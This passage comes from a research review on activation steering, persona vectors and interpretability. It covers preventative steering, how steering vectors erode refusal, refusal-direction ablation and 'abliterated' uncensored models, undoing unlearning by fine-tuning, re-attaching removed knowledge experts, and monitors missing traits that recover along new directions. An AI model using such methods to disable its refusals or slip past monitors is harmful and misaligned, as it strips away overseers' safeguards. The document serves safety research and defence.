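In preventative steering, a developer adds the persona vector during fine-tuning and stops adding it afterwards. Adding an unwanted trait during training can help prevent it for the same reason that inoculation prompting can. Suppose a model's reading along the vector starts at 1, and the model fits its training data best at 5. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights to raise the reading by 4. If the developer adds 3 throughout training, the weights need to raise it by only 1, so the reading is 2 once the developer stops.

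The same arithmetic explains why subtracting the vector during training can backfire. If the developer subtracts 3, the weights have to supply 7, and the reading ends at 8 when the subtraction stops. Nadaf cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which steering a 7-billion-parameter model away from a misaligned persona during fine-tuning raised misalignment from 24% to 51%. Penalizing the trait instead is also unreliable. According to Nadaf, Chen and colleagues found that a model trained with such a penalty came to represent the trait along other directions.

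Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, relate the method to emergent misalignment, where a model can learn either a narrow task or a broader trait from the same bad data. Preventative steering is supposed to supply the broader trait so that the model has only the narrow task left to learn. They recommended the method because it preserved MMLU scores.

*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether preventative steering also preserved refusal. The team fine-tuned three chat models on data that showed either sycophancy or hallucination. Without steering, scores for the trained trait rose to 89–100%. The strongest preventative steering lowered sycophancy to 28% in Llama 3.1 8B but only to 60% and 76% in the two Qwen models. Hallucination stayed at 70% or higher in all three.

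Steering affected refusal much more than it affected hallucination. After fine-tuning on the hallucination data without steering, HarmBench attacks succeeded 61% to 91% of the time. With the strongest steering, they succeeded 4% to 22% of the time. Most of this drop occurred at steering strengths that left hallucination above 96%. The hallucination data had apparently weakened refusal by itself, and steering may mainly have prevented that.

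The side effect was welcome in this case, but with sycophancy it was unpredictable. In the larger Qwen model, compliance with one set of unsafe requests rose from 42% to 59%, while the score on another benchmark improved slightly. MMLU scores never changed by more than 2.1 points within a set of runs, so a developer who checked only general ability would have missed these changes. Tang and colleagues ran each setting once, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

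They also subtracted the vectors at run time, which brought both traits below 6%. But they did this to the original models, where the traits started at only 4% to 34%, so the two methods are not directly comparable. Subtracting the hallucination vector also made Llama's answers much less coherent. These tests also don't show whether preventative steering leaves hidden triggers behind, as inoculation prompting can.

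### Steering that weakens refusal

Side effects of this kind are common because directions for different traits are rarely orthogonal. Steering with a vector v at strength α changes the activations' component along the unit refusal direction u by α(v · u). A vector for an unrelated trait will therefore also push the model towards or away from refusal unless v · u is zero.

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, measured the damage with vectors for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), power-seeking and self-awareness. They gave three models harmful requests, either plain or combined with one of six techniques for getting past refusal. The table shows how often the model gave a harmful answer, averaged over the three vectors and seven kinds of request.

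| Condition | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original steering vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Vector with the usual refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Vector with a learned direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

Some cases were much worse than the averages. With one combination of vector and attack, Llama's rate rose to 51%, although the worst rate without steering was under 5%. These figures are for steering towards the traits, but a developer would more often want to steer away from a trait like power-seeking. Steering away usually made the attacks less successful in the Qwen models, but in Llama several attacks became more successful whichever way the researchers steered.

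Removing the usual refusal direction from the vector helped little, which fits the evidence that refusal can depend on more than one direction. Li and Kasneci therefore searched for a different direction whose removal would restore refusal of harmful requests, keep the intended effect of steering and not increase refusals of harmless requests. They learned this direction using plain requests and three of the attack techniques, and the correction also worked against the three they had held back. On average, the corrected vectors had 88% to 113% of the original effect on the target trait. In Llama, refusals of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones rose by up to about 4 points.

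The damage to refusal is therefore mostly separable from the useful part of a steering vector, at least in these three models. But the developer has to know which side effect to look for, and nobody could run this search for every behaviour a vector might disturb.

### Does later fine-tuning undo a steering edit?

Ablating a direction or scaling the activation along it can be made permanent through an equivalent edit to the weights, so a developer can release a model that is already steered. Adding a constant vector does not fit into the weights in this way. In August 2026, Glass, Tucker and colleagues tested whether these weight edits survive ordinary further training in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*

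They edited five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters to suppress refusal, then trained copies of each in two ways. One was supervised fine-tuning on a general instruction dataset in which about 0.1% of the answers were refusals. The other was reinforcement learning with a reward model that gave harmful answers low scores. The table shows how often each model refused 100 harmful requests.

| Model | Original | After the edit | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
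|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97% | 8% | 63% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 1% | 51% | 1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 98% | 4% | 45% | 3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 99% | 12% | 86% | 14% |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 60% | 4% | 62% | 10% |

They calculated the share of the steering effect that survived as

(original rate − rate after training) ÷ (original rate − rate after the edit)

For Qwen3 14B after supervised fine-tuning, this is (0.99 − 0.86) ÷ (0.99 − 0.12), or about 15%. On average, the edit lost 69% of its effect after supervised fine-tuning and 2% after reinforcement learning. The two training methods were run with different data and settings, so the difference may not come from the method.

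No run reversed more than 0.8% of the edit to the weights, even when refusal returned completely, so the models must have recovered refusal some other way. A developer who found the edit intact in the weights would have wrongly concluded that refusal was still suppressed.

Glass and colleagues also edited the models to give shorter answers. The average answer fell from 108 tokens to 61, and was 69 after supervised fine-tuning and 59 after reinforcement learning. This edit mostly lasted, perhaps because few training examples rewarded long answers, although one model returned to its original length. The researchers suggest that an edit weakens when later training pushes against it, but they did not vary the number of opposing examples to confirm this.

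The same thing could plausibly happen with personas, though Glass and colleagues did not test them. If a developer edits out sycophancy and a customer then fine-tunes the model on data with a few flattering answers, the trait may come back, possibly along a different direction, where a monitor built for the old one would not detect it. Glass and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that steering along the original direction would no longer work on a behaviour that had recovered in this way.

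Fine-tuning can also reduce misalignment. Wang and colleagues took a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and realigned it with about 120 examples of secure code. Training it on correct health advice instead worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned. But the model realigned with health advice was still more likely to write insecure code, so the health training had mainly suppressed the broad misalignment without reversing what the model had first learned.

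### Adding toxic data to make toxicity easier to remove

If a trait's direction overlaps with those of other traits, steering along it will have side effects. Showing the model more of the trait during pretraining may separate its direction from the others. This possibility is the strongest argument that localizing a disposition can be better than trying to keep it out of the model.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, define the entanglement of a feature as its largest absolute cosine similarity with any other feature:

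Eᵢ = max over j ≠ i of |vᵢ · vⱼ|

where each v is the unit direction for one feature. If the entanglement is 0.8, steering by 5 units along the feature also shifts another feature by 4. If it is 0.2, the shift is only 1. A model usually has more features than dimensions, so it cannot make all of them orthogonal. In a tiny transformer with 12 features and four dimensions, a feature that was rare in the training data was more entangled than the others, and adding examples of it reduced the difference.

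The researchers then trained versions of Olmo-1B on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. They subtracted a toxicity direction from the 30 attention heads where toxicity was easiest to detect. The table compares a model trained only on clean text with one whose training data was 10% toxic. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100 on the models' continuations of test prompts, and the loss on ordinary text indicates how much the steering reduced general ability.

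| Steering | Clean data: toxicity | Clean data: loss | 10% toxic data: toxicity | 10% toxic data: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| Weak | 36.3 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 28.3 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 19.8 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained on toxic data was more toxic than the clean model. With weak steering, it was less toxic than the clean model under strong steering, and it lost much less general ability. Strong steering reduced the toxic-data model's general ability more than the clean model's, so it is fairer to compare them at settings where they lose similar amounts of ability. The toxic-data model was less toxic in that comparison too.

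The benefit extended to preference training (DPO), which left the clean model with a toxicity score of 38.9 and the 10% model with 27.5. Supervised fine-tuning gave only a small advantage. With strong steering, an optimized attack prompt succeeded 38.5% of the time against the 10% model and 46% against the clean one. Above 10% toxic text, toxicity under steering rose again but stayed below the clean model's.

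The explanation is less certain than the result. Li, Chen and colleagues measured entanglement directly in the tiny transformer. In Olmo-1B, they instead measured how accurately linear probes identified toxic text. Accuracy was about one percentage point higher on average when 25% of the training data was toxic, and the difference was clearer in the best attention heads, which are the ones steering uses. Higher probe accuracy is consistent with less entanglement but does not establish it.

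Filtering may not be able to keep toxicity out of a model. It did not reliably protect the models that O'Brien and colleagues examined, and even the clean Olmo model here scored 41.4. If a disposition, unlike a dangerous fact, can't be filtered out, a developer has good reason to make it easy to find.

However, the safety gain lasts only while the steering is on. Anyone who can switch it off has a model that is more toxic than one trained on clean data. Li, Chen and colleagues used models with one billion parameters, and they did not fine-tune the steered models to see how quickly toxicity returned. Toxicity is also unusually easy to recognize in text, so deception or power-seeking may not become more separable just because a model reads more examples of them.

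### Is control by direction stable enough to rely on?

Most tests of steering use small models that answer a single question. *Present but Rescaled* (Pinto, 2026) points out that developers calibrate steering almost entirely in this setting, although they increasingly deploy models as agents that use tools over many steps. A steering strength that suppresses a trait in chat may be too weak or too strong when the model acts as an agent.

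Larger models may also resist steering. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, an online forum essay, notes that when steering pushes Llama 3.3 70B off topic, the model can already recover, sometimes stopping partway through its answer and returning to the original question. The essay argues that developers should prepare for steering to fail before they build a safety plan around it. This is only an early warning, because recovering from an irrelevant topic is different from recovering a suppressed persona.

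On present evidence, a direction is not stable enough to be the main safeguard against a misaligned persona. It is more useful for monitoring, because a false alarm does little harm and an early signal can prompt a closer look. A provider that runs its own model can also subtract a direction as a temporary measure, if it also tests refusal and other traits and repeats those tests whenever it trains the model further. The developer of an open model can do neither once other people are running and fine-tuning their own copies.

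## Does localization make a disposition easier to exploit?

If a developer can subtract a direction to suppress an unwanted persona, someone else can add it to bring the persona out. The argument that localization makes a model more dangerous generalizes this point. It has three premises:

1. A localized trait has an address, such as a direction, a module, a set of weights or a prompt.
2. Anyone who can write to that address can switch the trait on.
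3. Publishing the address, or releasing a model that contains it, makes misuse cheaper.

If all three are true, a developer who localizes an unwanted trait does part of an attacker's work.

### Can an attacker find the address?

Developers who localize a trait during training choose where in the model to put it. Anyone who had the weights of the model Ghosal and colleagues trained, and knew their rule for assigning neurons to sources, could find the neurons for any source.

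If nobody put a trait in a particular part of a model, knowing where to look for it may not be useful. In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026) tried four ways of locating knowledge in small open models and deleting only that part. None clearly did better than edits that skip the search. One method lowered accuracy on facts about film directors from 90% to between 66% and 70% before it began to damage neighbouring facts. Ordinary RMU lowered accuracy by about 70 points, although Proud and Fram did not check its side effects when it removed that much. An attacker looking for the same facts would face the same difficulty.

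Hiding the location of an existing disposition is much less effective. A defence called decoy direction optimization is meant to mislead attackers about which direction controls refusal. Proud and Fram applied it to 12 copies of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, five of which passed their initial checks. They then optimized an ablation against each of the five, and refusal rates fell from at least 98.6% to at most 3.1%. The attacked models wrote fewer correct answers than undefended ones, so the defence may have made the attack somewhat less useful. But the attack aimed only to remove refusal, and a different attack might have preserved more correct answers.

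### Four kinds of exploitation

What an attacker can do with an address depends on what is there.

| Exploitation | What has to be true | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Disabling a safeguard | The safeguard needs the address, and the harmful ability remains | Demonstrated in many open models |
| Undoing a suppression | The suppression needs the address, and the knowledge remains | Demonstrated for several unlearning methods |
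| Amplifying a trait | Writing to the address is sufficient to produce the trait | Demonstrated in experiments, but harm to users only inferred |
| Re-attaching a module | The module is sufficient when added to the public model | Demonstrated by developers, but theft only inferred |

An attacker who disables a safeguard or undoes a suppression removes something from the model, so the relevant test is whether the removed part was necessary for the behavior it supported. Amplifying a trait or re-attaching a module requires a test of sufficiency instead, because the attacker needs the addition to produce the behavior. Evidence for one does not carry over to the other. The success of refusal ablation, for instance, does not show whether an attacker can switch on deception by adding a direction.

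Suppression often fails even when no one uses the disposition's location to undo it. Proud and Fram used RMU on a single layer of Qwen3-8B to make the model worse at programming in Perl. In all five runs, they could stop at the intended level without exceeding their limits on damage to other skills. Each model then regained at least half of its lost performance after fine-tuning on eight examples. Stopping at the intended level within those limits was harder when they edited more layers. In one run that edited every layer, the share of Perl problems the model solved fell from 46% to 11% within six training steps.

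This does not show that narrow suppression is easier to undo than broad suppression, because Proud and Fram report the attack only for the single-layer edits. Fine-tuning also does not require the attacker to know where the edit is, and the same was true for refusal. Models trained to refuse while their refusal direction was ablated still refused at least 89% of the time after a later ablation, compared with 0% for models given ordinary refusal training. But fine-tuning removed refusal from both kinds of model within eight steps, the smallest number tested.

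The evidence on amplification comes mainly from the persona experiments, in which adding a direction made a well-behaved model give misaligned answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on models' internal mechanisms, states that steering can induce harmful behaviour as easily as suppress it, but does not measure this. In Nadaf's experiments, inducing misalignment was easier than removing it.

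Someone who wants dangerous instructions gains little from a malicious persona, because disabling refusal is more direct. Amplifying a disposition seems more useful to someone who runs a model for other people. For example, the operator of a companion chatbot could make it more flattering to keep customers talking. The persona experiments did not test this kind of misuse.

Barez and colleagues also warn that people could use knowledge editing to plant misinformation, and that more precise edits would be harder to detect. This risk is real but does not depend on localization, since Hase and colleagues were able to rewrite facts at almost any layer.

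### Stolen and re-attached modules

The best evidence on re-attachment comes from mixture-of-experts models. Each layer in these models contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) added eight experts to every layer of three already trained models and trained the new experts to take over hazardous knowledge. They removed these experts, used RMU to suppress the hazardous knowledge that remained, and then put the experts back. The table shows accuracy on WMDP, where guessing scores 25%.

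| Model and subject | Experts removed | Experts put back | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 32.4% | 80.8% | 83.2% |
| Intern-S2, biology | 29.6% | 61.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemma 4, biology | 33.6% | 71.0% | 78.9% |
| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 28.2% | 46.5% | 57.6% |
| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 26.3% | 52.8% | 58.9% |
| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 29.4% | 38.9% | 50.8% |

Putting the experts back restored between 44% and 95% of the lost accuracy, so they were sufficient for much of the capability when combined with the rest of the model. It is less clear that they were necessary, because in Intern-S2, removing them before the RMU step lowered biology accuracy only from 79.4% to 64.3%. Removing the same number of the model's original experts at random left accuracy at 78.9%, so the drop came from the experts that Jin and colleagues had trained.

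The experts still worked even though RMU had changed the rest of the model after their removal. A stolen module might therefore work with a public model that has changed somewhat since the developer detached the module. Jin and colleagues did not test theft or a public model fine-tuned by someone else.

A thief might not need the module to recover the biology knowledge. When Jin and colleagues removed the extra experts and fine-tuned the models on 250 million tokens of general instruction data, biology accuracy rose to 63.0% in Qwen3.5, 64.6% in Intern-S2 and 55.7% in Gemma 4. Intern-S2 scored higher this way than it had with the experts re-attached. Their main results are lower, at 42.8% for Qwen3.5, because they fine-tuned the model with the experts attached and removed them afterwards. Only someone who has the experts can do that, so the higher figures better indicate what a member of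 the public could recover.

How much a theft matters also depends on whether the rest of the model is public. If the provider keeps the whole model on its own servers, a thief has to break in whether or not the knowledge is in a module, and a stolen module is useless without the rest. If the rest is public, one leaked module gives everyone the full model, and the provider cannot recall it. The module is also a fairly small file, since in Qwen3.5 it is 8 of the 264 experts in each layer. Jin and colleagues propose publishing the reduced model and giving the full one to authorized users. That plan is much safer if those users can only send requests to the full model than if they receive a copy.

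### Did publishing the refusal direction add much risk?

Arditi and colleagues answered this objection in the forum post announcing their result, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* (2024). They argued that people could already remove safety training cheaply by fine-tuning, and that every chat model they had studied also had a public version without safety training. Their method was simpler and cheaper, but they thought disclosing it introduced no new risk.

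Their later measurements partly support this. On HarmBench, searching for a separate attack prompt for each request succeeded about as often as their edit in two Qwen models (80% and 84%), and more often in the Llama 2 models with their default system prompts. An attacker could therefore get past refusal without the direction, but would have to repeat the search for every request instead of making one edit that covers them all.

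The argument from public base models is weaker. A base model has no safety training to remove, but it doesn't follow instructions reliably, so a user has to train it before it is as convenient as an edited chat model. The argument also doesn't apply when a developer releases only the chat version.

The main counter-argument is that an easier and more precise edit lets more people use uncensored models. One of the project's supervisors later wrote that about 5,000 models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, had "abliterated" in their names, and that three had more than 100,000 downloads each. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original uncensored models on the site. It also found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used such models, and classified about 410 of these applications (25%) as explicitly malicious.

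But demand for uncensored models existed before the refusal direction was known. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face, with the number of new ones growing from 42 to 872 between April 2023 and March 2025. That growth began a year before the forum post. The technique may have sped it up, but we can't tell from these counts how many uncensored models people would have made without it.

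Most users do not have to edit anything, because once someone has published a good uncensored copy, everyone else can download it. 10a Labs found that people had repackaged each original uncensored model 2.4 times on average, and that 43% of the applications mentioned Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. Making the edit easier therefore matters less than it would if every user had to do it. Making it more precise may matter more, because an uncensored model is more useful if it has kept its abilities.

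Modified open models can also cause serious harm even when no one has located the relevant disposition inside them. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* says that modified open image generators have become the most common tools for producing AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

### Interpretability as dual-use research

Barez and colleagues call research on models' internal mechanisms "inherently dual-use". They suggest that an attacker who knows how a model refuses could write prompts that avoid triggering the refusal mechanism. If a developer publishes the features that a monitor tracks, an attacker could likewise look for inputs that don't activate them.

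These are mostly warnings rather than measured results. Attackers can also sometimes exploit a mechanism without knowing about it. Arditi and colleagues found that some attack suffixes, strings of text that an automated search adds to a prompt, work partly by suppressing the refusal direction, even though the search does not use that direction.

In their survey, Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers weigh the harm before publishing details of a safety mechanism and work with the developer to fix any weakness first. Developers should combine several different safeguards and test them against attackers who know exactly how they work. But Barez and colleagues oppose restricting the research itself, because openness lets other people check results and find failures. Publication of the refusal direction gives this view some support, since it also led to defences such as ReFAT. Disclosure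 helps less with open models, though, because developers cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded.

### Switches for authorized users

Developers sometimes want to be able to turn a dangerous capability back on. For example, a vaccine researcher may need answers about a virus that the provider would not give to everyone. Roland and colleagues note that providers now restrict access mainly at the level of whole models, so a customer gets either every capability or a model that is weaker at everything. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposes giving cyber defenders better access than attackers. It similarly distinguishes controls on a model's general abilities, which are easier to apply but have more side effects, from controls specific to cybersecurity, which are narrower and may need further research.

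*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes putting each sensitive subject in its own expert module. When a module becomes active, the provider checks whether the user may see its contents. A user who found a way to keep the module inactive would avoid the check but also lose the knowledge. This safeguard works only if the rest of the model lacks that knowledge, and the proposal is still theoretical.

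Judging by Jin and colleagues' measurements, module activity could be a useful but imperfect signal. The router gave the new experts 65% to 76% of the total weight it assigned to experts on biology text, but only 35% to 47% on cybersecurity text. On general text, the share reached 20% in one model, so a sensitive alarm would also interrupt harmless requests.

Wybitul estimates that an identity check costs under $2 per user and that requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect 0.85% of requests. For the most dangerous subjects, he suggests relying on existing professional certificates, which could exclude researchers in countries that do not issue them. Linking requests to real identities also creates a risk of surveillance.

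Providers can also relax refusal for authorized users without moving any knowledge. In May 2026, Tan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *PALETTE*, introduced a method that does this for one subject at a time. It scores each candidate refusal direction r by

score(r) = αP_A(r) − (1 − α)P_D(r)

where P_A is the probability that the model answers authorized prompts once it is steered against r, P_D is the same probability for prompts that should stay blocked, and α sets the balance between them. With α = 0.5, a direction that unlocks 90% of authorized prompts and 50% of blocked ones scores 0.2. A direction that unlocks 80% and 10% scores 0.35, so it is the better choice. The method also checks that the direction changes ordinary answers as little as possible. It then trains a small adapter that shifts the activations on authorized prompts and leaves them unchanged on others.

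The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B refused requests in each area, depending on which subject the provider had authorized.

| Authorized subject | Chemistry | Biology | Cybersecurity | Other harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.4% | 93.3% | 98.0% | 99.3% |
| Chemistry | 7.2% | 75.2% | 98.7% | 97.7% |
| Biology | 87.7% | 10.1% | 97.5% | 95.4% |
| Cybersecurity | 93.5% | 85.4% | 2.9% | 85.2% |

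The control is fairly selective. The model answered 54% of authorized questions correctly and 7% of unauthorized ones, compared with 45% and 41% for an earlier steering method. But authorizing one subject also weakened refusals in others. Authorizing chemistry lowered refusal of biology requests by 18 points, and authorizing cybersecurity lowered refusal of other harmful requests by 14. This effect increased when the examples that should stay blocked did not include a closely related subject.

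The provider keeps the adapters on its own servers, and users can only send requests. Security depends on this restriction, and the method assumes that the provider has already verified each user. A leaked adapter would help only someone who had the model's weights, and that person could already train a similar adapter or remove refusal in other ways. A leaked knowledge module is more serious because it can supply information that the public model lacks.

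### A cost comparison with invented numbers

Someone with enough computing power can always train a new model, so Proud and Fram argue that developers should aim to make recovery expensive rather than impossible. Whether localization makes recovery expensive depends on who the attackers are and what access they have. The following example uses invented numbers to show how these factors combine.

Suppose 1,000 people try to misuse a hosted model through prompts, 50 try through a fine-tuning service, and 2 steal the weights. The percentages in the table are each person's chance of recovering the unwanted trait within a fixed budget.

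| Access | People | Trait spread out | Localized, kept and monitored | Localized and deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 1,000 | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Fine-tuning service | 50 | 60% | 12% | 20% |
| Stolen weights | 2 | 90% | 100% | 30% |
| Expected successes | | 81.8 | 18 | 15.6 |

Without the monitor, the localized model would be as easy to attack as one with the trait spread out. The monitor stops 80% of the attacks that would have succeeded, which lowers the success rate from 5% to 1% for prompts and from 60% to 12% for fine-tuning. Someone who steals the model faces no monitor and only has to turn the trait on, so theft is slightly more dangerous than it would be if the trait were spread out. Localization still helps overall because most attackers use the model through the provider. Deleting the trait works a little better, but it also removes the capability for vetted users.

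Localization can also make things worse. Suppose the monitor stops only 10% of attempts that would otherwise succeed, and localization makes the suppression so easy to undo that fine-tuning would succeed 90% of the time without a monitor. The expected number of successes is then 45 + 40.5 + 2 = 87.5, more than if the developer had left the trait spread out.

An open release has no monitor, and one successful attacker can share the result with everyone. If each of N people independently has a chance q of recovering the trait and publishing the modified model, the chance that at least one public copy appears is

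1 − (1 − q)^N

With 1,000 people and q = 1%, the chance of a public copy is 99.996%. If knowing the disposition's location raises q to 5%, that chance barely changes because it was already close to 100%. Arditi and colleagues' reply is convincing under these conditions.

But suppose developers made fine-tuning attacks so difficult that q fell to 0.01%. The chance of a public copy would then be 9.5%. If knowing the disposition's location raised q back to 1%, a public copy would be nearly certain again. The argument against localization is therefore weak for open models whose safeguards people can already remove easily. It would become much stronger if developers blocked the other attacks but left a working switch for the disposition in the released weights.
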